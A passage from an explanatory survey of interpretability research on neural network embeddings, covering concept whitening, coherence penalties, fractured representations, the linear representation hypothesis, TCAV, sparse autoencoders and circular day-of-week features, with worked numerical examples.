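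2. Rotate the result so that photographs of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, photographs of the second concept on the second axis, and so on.

Whitened embeddings have a covariance matrix equal to the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any rotation R keeps them whitened, because the new covariance is R I Rᵀ = I. Unlabelled data therefore cannot identify the axes, but here the designer can use labels to choose a rotation that puts "bed" on one axis and "airplane" on another.

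Chen, Bei and Rudin reported that networks with concept whitening had accuracy close to that of the same networks without it. They checked how well each axis separated its concept from the others, but did not test whether concept whitening helped people predict the networks' answers.

The names on the axes can still mislead. Photographs of beds usually show pillows, so a coordinate that tracked beds exactly would be correlated with one that tracked pillows exactly. Whitening makes coordinates uncorrelated, so at least one of the two axes has to track something other than its name. Most axes may also have no name. A layer with 512 coordinates and ten labelled concepts leaves 502 coordinates unexplained, and later layers can rely on them.

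### Pinning down a single concept

Labelling every axis takes a lot of work, so the blog post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tests fixing the position of only one concept. It trained a small autoencoder to turn the red, green and blue values of a colour into four numbers and back. One penalty pulled colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point. Other penalties pushed the embeddings to have length 1, kept different colours apart, and pulled vivid colours into the plane of the first two coordinates. The labels were deliberately unreliable, with pure red labelled "red" only half of the time.

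The vivid colours formed a colour wheel, with red in its assigned place and the other main colours at regular intervals around it. The rotation argument helps explain why anchoring one colour had such a large effect. A wheel in a known plane can rotate freely until one colour is fixed. After that, the only other possible arrangement is the mirror image, with green and blue swapped. The anchor did not create the wheel, though, because a penalty already held the vivid colours in the plane.

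Colours are an unusually favourable case because three numbers describe them completely and people already arrange them in a wheel. The network had only a few hundred weights. The post does not establish how much performance a larger model would lose, and it reports no test of whether people understood the network better.

### Making each coordinate respond to one neighbourhood

*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "coherence" penalty that encourages each coordinate of an embedding to respond to inputs that lie close together. The penalty needs no concept labels. The idea comes from brain cells that each respond to one continuous range of head directions, so a researcher can tell from their activity which way an animal is facing.

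The method requires embeddings without negative numbers. For each coordinate, it gives every input a weight wᵢ equal to the square of that coordinate's value, divided by the sum of the squares over all inputs. It then finds the weighted average m of the embeddings rᵢ and measures how far they spread around it:

spread = Σ wᵢ ‖rᵢ − m‖²

If a coordinate responds equally to two inputs whose embeddings are 1 unit apart, the spread, or mean squared distance from their midpoint, is 0.25. If the embeddings are 10 units apart, the spread is 25. A sparsity penalty would treat both cases alike, because it only discourages coordinates from responding to many inputs. The full method divides the spread by a typical squared distance, so shrinking all the embeddings doesn't reduce the result. It also applies the same idea to the set of coordinates that respond to each input, and it penalises inputs that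 no coordinate describes well.

Gaukstad and colleagues tested the penalty on an autoencoder for pictures of the digit 6 at 72 angles. With the penalty, every coordinate responded mainly to one range of angles, compared with 63% of coordinates with a sparsity penalty and 44% with neither penalty. The error in rebuilding the pictures was nearly the same in all three cases (0.011, 0.010 and 0.012, respectively).

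With two digits, 3 and 7, different random starts led to two different arrangements. In some runs the digits stayed separate, and in others they merged into a single circle of angles that no longer distinguished 3 from 7. Both arrangements satisfied the penalty equally well. The second is just as regular as the first, but only the first would help explain an answer if the task were to tell the digits apart. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably produced the first arrangement.

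The researchers also trained a small language model with 256 coordinates for each word. For each coordinate, they gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, the ten words that activated it most strongly and asked whether all ten belonged to a common category. On average, 88 coordinates passed, with categories such as years, family relations and units of measurement. None passed when the researchers required only that the numbers be non-negative. The loss in performance was negligible, but about two-thirds of the coordinates failed this test, and no person took part in the judging.

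The penalty may be least useful for classifiers. Gaukstad and colleagues did not test it on one, and they note that training on class labels already removes most of the variation within each class. After neural collapse, a coordinate that responds to one neighbourhood can indicate little more than the class.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Designers add these penalties because they doubt that training alone will produce readable axes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes the same concept separately in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another. For example, the neurons that control a person's hair colour might also change the foliage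 behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once and can vary it without disturbing the others.

Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Recording one neuron's value at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron does. A person can therefore inspect the whole network by eye.

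One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as a standard layered one without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, and it draws a skull that looks identical. They trained it with gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error.

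In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches of fine detail that look little like a skull. The left and right sides of the image do not match until the output layer, after twelve earlier layers.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In a network that draws an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing one weight in the trained networks distorts the whole picture and almost always breaks its symmetry.

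The two skull networks give the same colour for every pixel, so testing their outputs can't show whether an explanation of how they produce them is correct. Someone who sees only the output might say that the network represents half a skull and uses it for both sides, which is roughly true of the evolved network but false of the trained one. A person who believed this of the trained network would still predict every pixel correctly, and would go wrong only when predicting the effect of changing the weights.

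### Is the disorder real, and does it matter?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that do not line up with its neurons, as the rotation argument suggests it might be. They used principal component analysis, which re-describes each layer along the directions in which its embeddings vary most. The trained network then looked slightly tidier, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. They also repeated the weight changes in random directions, which favours no particular set of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its shape.

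Symmetry is a good property to check because rotating the axes can't destroy it. If every neuron in a layer has the same value at mirrored pixels, so does every weighted sum of those neurons. Principal components are only one of infinitely many choices of axes, so the trained network could still have some hidden order, but the random changes make it unlikely.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only three pictures, of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers chose which weight changes to display, trying to show both kinds of network at their best, though they also published the complete set. They judged which changes were meaningful without asking independent participants. The evolved networks are also rare successes, since most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs and people spent many generations choosing among them.

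Learning symmetry also has little benefit when a network is trained on a single picture. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might work more efficiently if it represented both sides together. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

Later work suggests that gradient descent does not always produce this disorder. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), it can find well-organised solutions to the same kind of task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. Two of its four authors also worked on the original study.

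The method adds a second network that compresses the main network's internal values into only two or four numbers, then reconstructs them. Training penalizes the main network for any reconstruction errors. Symmetric patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so this penalty pushes the main network towards regular patterns. On the butterfly, successful runs produced neurons that were more symmetric and had clearer shapes than those of an ordinary trained network. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

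Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small language-model-style network to divide numbers modulo 97, on the same 97-hour clock as the earlier addition task. Such networks often memorise their training problems quickly and only learn to solve new ones much later. With standard weight decay, the typical network needed 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. Regular internal patterns therefore seem to help a network generalise, at least on this task, but the study did not test whether they help a person explain the network's answers.

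It is much less clear whether large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for different kinds of object. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers reply that more training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it, just as the skull network is fractured despite its perfect output. That is possible, but then good performance can't count against the hypothesis, and only evidence from inside the models can settle the question.

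The internal evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules instead of one general method. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly curves that other researchers found for days of the week and colours, which suggest that models represent those topics in a unified way. Sheppard and colleagues propose that models may do this for well-covered topics but represent rarely covered ones in fragments. If so, short and faithful explanations would be hardest to find for unusual inputs, where people have the most reason to want them.

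## Concepts as directions

A property can be readable without having its own axis. In the rotated embedding of circles and squares, neither coordinate tracked shape, but adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2 gives the shape exactly. Shape has a diagonal direction in that space, and a person who knows the direction can read the shape from any embedding. An embedding with 512 coordinates has 512 axes but an unlimited number of directions.

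The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis, and it isn't always clear which version they assume.

### Reading, changing and adding

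The phrase covers at least three claims:

- **Reading:** the dot product of an embedding with one vector tells how strongly a concept is present.
- **Changing:** adding one vector to the embedding changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.
- **Adding:** an embedding is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of that concept.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claims about reading and changing exact for the last layer of a language model. The model turns the text so far into an embedding h, and its readout has a vector w for every word. A word's probability is proportional to exp(w · h), so for any two words

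log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = (w_queen − w_king) · h

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept is linear if the differences between the paired vectors all point the same way, so that each is a positive multiple of one vector r. The concept can then be read from h, because the formula gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one as α(r · h), where α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

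Changing a concept may require a different vector from the one used to read it. Adding v to h changes the log-odds by α(r · v), so v makes the female words more likely if r · v is positive. To keep the output's language unchanged, v must also have a dot product of zero with the vector used to read language. Suppose we read gender with (1, 0) and French with (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) makes the output more female but also more French. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on French, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

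*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why these two kinds of vector are easy to confuse. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently under the rescaling from the cat and dog example. If a network triples one coordinate and its readout compensates, that coordinate is tripled in the vector that changes a concept and divided by three in the vector that reads it. The cosine between the two vectors can therefore change even though the network behaves the same way. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the ordinary dot product with one based on how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. Under their assumptions, concepts that can vary independently become perpendicular, and the same vector can be used to read a concept and to change it.

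They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well the left-out pair lined up with it. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions could also be used to change the model's output. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely, and adding a larger multiple of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

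Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. The online article *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

The theory covers only the last layer, and only concepts with a natural opposite. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), extends it to concepts without an opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. Neither version implies that an embedding is a sum of nameable concepts. A network could have a good direction for gender even if most of its embedding were not such a sum.

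How easily a concept can be read from a network also depends on how the researcher defines it, and the most obvious definition may not be the best one. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead used probes to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%.

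The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false because some networks place the days of the week around a circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, that some concepts are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly any result could count against it. For explaining decisions, it is more useful to ask whether a particular concept has a direction in a particular layer and whether the output depends on that direction.

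### What analogies showed

The idea that concepts are directions owes much of its appeal to the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The arithmetic works better on some tests than on others. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

Even the successes prove less than they seem to, because the usual scoring does not allow any of the three words in the question as an answer. Take these vectors:

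| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (2, 3) |
| woman | (2, 4) |
| king | (10, 2) |
| queen | (9, 1) |
| cabbage | (1, 8) |

Going from "man" to "woman" adds 1 to the second number, while going from "king" to "queen" subtracts 1 from both numbers, so the two steps have different directions. Adding the "man" to "woman" step to "king" gives (10, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "king", 0.984 with "queen" and 0.40 with "cabbage". The nearest word is "king", but the rule excludes it, so the answer is "queen", which counts as a success on the test.

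Linzen objected in 2016 that if the step added to the third word is short, and the right answer is already that word's nearest neighbour, the analogy test counts the result as correct whatever the step's direction. Park and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it compares the directions of the differences themselves.

### Splitting a decision into concepts

If an embedding is a sum of concept directions, a person can read an explanation straight off the readout. Write the embedding as

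h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where each d is a concept direction, each a is the amount of that concept, and e is whatever the concepts leave out. The readout is a weighted sum, so

w · h + b = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e + b

Each concept contributes its amount times the weight that the readout gives to its direction.

Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves using three numbers. The direction for a curled tail is (1, 1, 0), for snow (1, −1, 0) and for blue eyes (0, 0, 1). A photograph has the embedding (5, 1, 2), which is exactly 3 parts curled tail, 2 parts snow and 2 parts blue eyes. Subtracting the wolf weights from the husky weights gives (3, −1, 1), and doing the same with the constants gives −9.

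| Concept | Amount | Readout weight | Contribution to husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Snow | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Blue eyes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Constants | | | −9 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The husky logit leads by 7, and snow contributes the most to that lead. Without the snow, husky would trail by 1 and the network would answer "wolf", but it would still answer "husky" without the curled tail. A reader of this table can guess that the network will have trouble with a husky in a kitchen, which they could not tell from the nearest-mean rule.

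The split is unique because three numbers hold three independent directions. Suppose the network also has a direction for sleds, (1, 0, 0), which lies halfway between curled tail and snow. One part tail plus one part snow now equals two parts sled, and the same embedding splits in many ways:

| Account | Curled tail | Snow | Sled | Blue eyes | Constants | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | −9 | 7 |
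| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −9 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 | −9 | 7 |

All three accounts add up exactly, but snow is the main reason in A and plays no part in C. Erasure can't show which is right, because removing the snow in A and removing the sled in C both flip the decision to "wolf". Editing the photograph would help, because if painting over the snow changes the network's answer, then snow mattered, whichever account is used.

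Overlap also makes the dot product an unreliable shortcut for measuring each concept. An embedding that contains only sled, (1, 0, 0), has a dot product of 1 with the snow direction, so snow would seem to be present too.

### Testing one concept at a time

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, avoid splitting the whole embedding. Their method, TCAV, asks how much a class depends on one concept that the user chooses:

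1. Collect photographs of the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their embeddings at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, measure how the zebra logit changes when its embedding moves slightly along v.
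5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the logit goes up. This is the TCAV score.

If z is the embedding of a photograph at the chosen layer and g(z) is the zebra logit that the rest of the network computes from it, the sensitivity in step 4 is

S = lim (g(z + εv) − g(z)) / ε = ∇g(z) · v

as ε shrinks to zero. Here ∇g(z) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each coordinate. A score of 0.9 means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 90% of zebra photographs.

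Any set of photographs produces a vector, but the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The score is much less informative at the last embedding, where it can only be 0 or 1. The logit there is g(z) = w · z + b, so the gradient is w and the sensitivity is w · v for every photograph. The sensitivity is therefore positive for all the zebras or for none of them. If the zebra weights are (2, −1) and the fitted direction is (0.60, 0.80), the sensitivity is 0.4 and the score is 1. If a different batch of random photographs turns the fitted direction by 13 degrees, to (0.40, 0.92), the sensitivity is −0.12 and the score is 0. An average over many runs can fall between 0 and 1, but it measures how steady the fitted direction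 is rather than any difference between zebras.

In earlier layers the gradient varies from photograph to photograph, so the score can take any value from 0 to 1. The score still depends only on whether the concept raises or lowers the zebra logit for each photograph, so a concept that raises every logit slightly gets the same score as one that determines every classification.

The fitted direction may also pick up more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because photographs of chief executives show suits. Park and colleagues likewise point out that if French texts are disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect French will partly detect men.

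To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with captions printed in them, and made the captions wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely followed these results, which is good evidence that the method can identify what a network uses, at least when the options are as distinct as a picture and a caption.

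### More concepts than coordinates

With TCAV, a person has to think of the concept first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's directions without that help. They are based on superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has coordinates if the concepts' directions overlap and only a few concepts are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues set out this idea in 2022.

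Two coordinates can hold three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.50, 0.87) and (−0.50, −0.87). When only the first is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative results with zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, the same method gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The nonzero results correspond to the right concepts but are half the true values. When all three are present, they cancel out and the embedding is zero. Larger spaces can hold a great many concepts with little interference, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude.

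A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It first turns an embedding h into a much longer list of amounts z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

z = f(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + c′

E and D are tables of learned weights, c and c′ are constants, and f sets small or negative values to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the embedding space, and researchers call the amount and its direction together a feature. In the standard form, training minimises

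‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so that the rebuilt embedding is accurate but uses few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ones with 73,728 features for a small language model whose embeddings have 2,304 coordinates, and let between 80 and 320 features be active at a time. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned it up, the model steered its answers towards the bridge.

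The sparsity penalty determines which rival account is chosen, as with the husky photograph, but the chosen account may be wrong. Accounts A and C use three concepts each, so counting concepts does not separate them. If every direction has length 1, as is common, the amounts add up to about 9.1 in account A and 7.4 in account C. The penalty therefore favors account C, which includes the sled, even if the photograph shows no sled. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction without taking the network's decisions into account, so a sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that varies little but strongly affects those decisions. It also tends to split a smooth curve into many separate features.

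For images, there is a way to start from names. CLIP is a network that places pictures and text in one embedding space. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses the embeddings of words as a fixed dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives its formula, which finds the amounts c that minimise

‖h − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

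where h is the embedding of a picture and each column of D is the embedding of a word. Every direction therefore comes with a name, and CLIP itself needs no retraining. But related words have overlapping embeddings, so the choice between "snow" and "sled" again depends on the penalty. The result also describes only what the embedding contains. To explain a decision, someone still has to multiply the amounts by the weights of a readout.

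### Good labels from random networks

Since nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by automated scores. One such score measures how well a feature's label fits. Researchers give a language model the label and passages with certain words marked, and the model predicts whether the marks show where the feature was active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing, so its features can't reflect learned concepts. Yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, its labels scored about as well as the trained model's. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the trained model's input embeddings with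 random noise, drawn afresh each time a word occurred, and label scores fell close to chance.

This is probably because random layers still preserve which word came in. A feature that responds only to the word "teapot" is easy to label and score, with or without training. Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, but not in random ones, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they had become more abstract. The scores did not reflect this difference. A good label score therefore shows that a description fits the passages that activate a feature, but it is no evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

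Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They made each embedding, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs rebuilt the embeddings fairly well, accounting for about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the true directions (one design found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

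They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random or nearly random. These did almost as well as normal ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests therefore aren't enough to show that an explanation is correct. The results don't prove that the normal features are meaningless, since the restricted autoencoders still learned their other parts.

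### Do the contributions add up?

The strongest recent evidence for learned features comes from testing how they affect the output. At the last layer, the features' contributions to the output add up exactly, because only a weighted sum follows. Features from an earlier layer can reinforce or cancel one another before they reach the output, so a list of their separate contributions may be misleading.

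In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how often this is a problem. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different subsets from the embedding, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then predicted the effect of removing new subsets by adding up a separate effect for each feature, and measured the share of the variation that this sum failed to predict.

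For subject-verb agreement in one model, the typical share was only 2.2%. Rotating the 16 contributions within the same space, while keeping their total unchanged, raised it to 12%. The learned features did better than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. Unlike the label scores, this test shows that the choice of directions matters and that the learned directions allow a simpler account.

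The sum was never perfect, though, because in all 57 settings some of the effect came from features acting together. Allowing for pairs of features improved the predictions in each of the 18 main comparisons. In one experiment, which steered a model on exam questions using several features at once, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the feature combinations was 0.59 using separate effects alone and 0.78 when pair effects were included. A short list of independent reasons is therefore a good approximation for simple grammar but a rougher one for harder tasks.

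### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a dictionary of features captures a model's concepts, it should help with practical tasks such as detecting a concept or controlling the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on both tasks. It tested two layers in each of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer, all taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features.

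The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is low if any one of these is poor.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
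| Light retraining (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average embeddings | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The linear classifier is nearly the best at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering. This fits the idea that detection and steering need different vectors. It also means that a direction that detects a concept well may have little to do with how the model uses that concept.

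Using labelled texts to choose the autoencoders' features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the automatic labels caused much of the failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA. This large improvement suggests that the dictionary already contained useful directions. However, relying on supervision weakens the method's original appeal, which was finding and naming concepts without it. LoRA itself also performed well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' tests.

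In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more thoroughly. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained classifiers on autoencoder features and on the raw embeddings. They expected features to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, rare classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. The features gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and under normal conditions they beat the best simpler method on only 2.2% of the tasks.

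A feature's description can mislead readers. One feature was described as "mentions of living rooms", so a reader would expect it to work in both English and French. It detected the English phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but it scored 0.64 on French translations and didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Features did reveal problems in the data. One that responded to bad grammar conflicted with many official labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels turned out to be wrong. Another showed that the AI texts in a collection of human and AI texts ended with a full stop more often, which a classifier could use as a shortcut to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier also led to both discoveries. They still see a practical advantage in features, because tools for labelling them already exist, and a theoretical one,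 because features can reveal many separate properties of varying importance, while a single classifier picks out only the most relevant property.

### What people did with concepts

Researchers have used language models to score labels far more often than they have tested whether people understand a decision better. Kim and colleagues tested 50 online workers using the networks trained on captioned photographs, but showed them heat maps of important pixels rather than TCAV scores. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence against heat maps, but it doesn't show whether TCAV scores would have helped.

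The best example of an expert using TCAV's results involves a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. After seeing this, a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. Her comment was specific enough to act on, but Kim and colleagues did not retrain the network to test whether this change would fix the errors.

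In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 online participants had to predict a classifier's output. They saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts with weights, decided which concepts were present, and used the weights to guess the answer. Another group saw example images instead. The researchers concluded that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. The concepts came from labelled data rather than from directions in the embedding space, so the study tests only the format of the explanation. But that format is the same weighted sum as in the husky table, and a sparse autoencoder with 80 active features is well over the limit even if its labels are right.

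Other study designs make a gain in prediction accuracy harder to interpret. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict text classifiers' outputs, first without an explanation and then with one. The classifiers were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so participants could score well just by giving the correct label. *ConSim* (2025) uses a stricter task, in which participants study one set of examples and then predict the outputs for another, but it allows a language model to replace the human participants.

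The closest thing to a user study of dictionary features is a small pilot by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026). *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes their tool, which ranks features by how often a news classifier errs when they are active. Five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders used it to explore the classifier for 30 minutes. They liked the rankings, which led them to groups of articles where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable. But they couldn't always tell what a feature meant. When they typed in a snippet that had activated a feature, the feature didn't always respond in the same way, because its activation also depended on the words that had surrounded the snippet. Kerrigan and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether the students could predict the classifier's answers.

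There is better evidence that features can help someone correct a model. In 2024, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when inferring people's professions from short biographies. A person reviewed the features that most influenced the classifier and marked those unrelated to profession. Switching those features off made the classifier rely much less on gender. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among the few cases where sparse autoencoders have helped with a real task, but they caution that each case examines only one example and that the comparisons vary in rigour.

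## Concepts on curves and surfaces

A concept direction suits a property that only gets stronger or weaker. It doesn't suit the days of the week, because they repeat. If Monday is at 1 on a line and Sunday is at 7, they are six steps apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. If the days are instead spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart on a circle, each is equally far from the day before and the day after.

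Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of embeddings a manifold. A circle takes up two coordinates, so one could try to describe it as two ordinary directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) counts such a description as legitimate only if the coordinates are reducible, meaning that some rotation and shift splits them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first, and separate directions for each breed of dog are an example of the second.

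The coordinates of points on a circle are neither independent nor sparse. On a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, a first coordinate of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 as possible values for the second. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence, because it looks the same from every angle. Both coordinates are also nonzero almost everywhere, so a person has to read them together.

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes by grouping similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and rebuilding the embeddings from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. The newer Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic,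 such as finding the day two days after Monday.

### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

The shape matters as soon as someone tries to change a concept. Put Monday at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1. Thursday is then at 154.3 degrees, and the straight midpoint between them lies at a distance of

cos(154.3° / 2) ≈ 0.22

from the centre. The table compares the straight path with the arc.

| Share of the way | Nearest day on the straight path | Distance to it | Nearest day on the arc | Distance to it |
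|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Monday | 0.65 | Tuesday | 0 |
| Half | Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.81 | Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.45 |
| Two thirds | Thursday | 0.65 | Wednesday | 0 |

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, and the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is almost that far from even the nearest day. The arc between them passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If a model has only produced embeddings near the circle, nobody can predict how it will handle one from the middle.

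### How text puts the months in a circle

Nobody tells a language model that the year is a cycle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the frequencies with which words occur near each other. They begin with simple word embedding models, which learn from nothing else. For two words i and j, let P_ij be how often they occur together, and P_i P_j how often they would do so by chance. The models learn vectors whose dot products approximate the score

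M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

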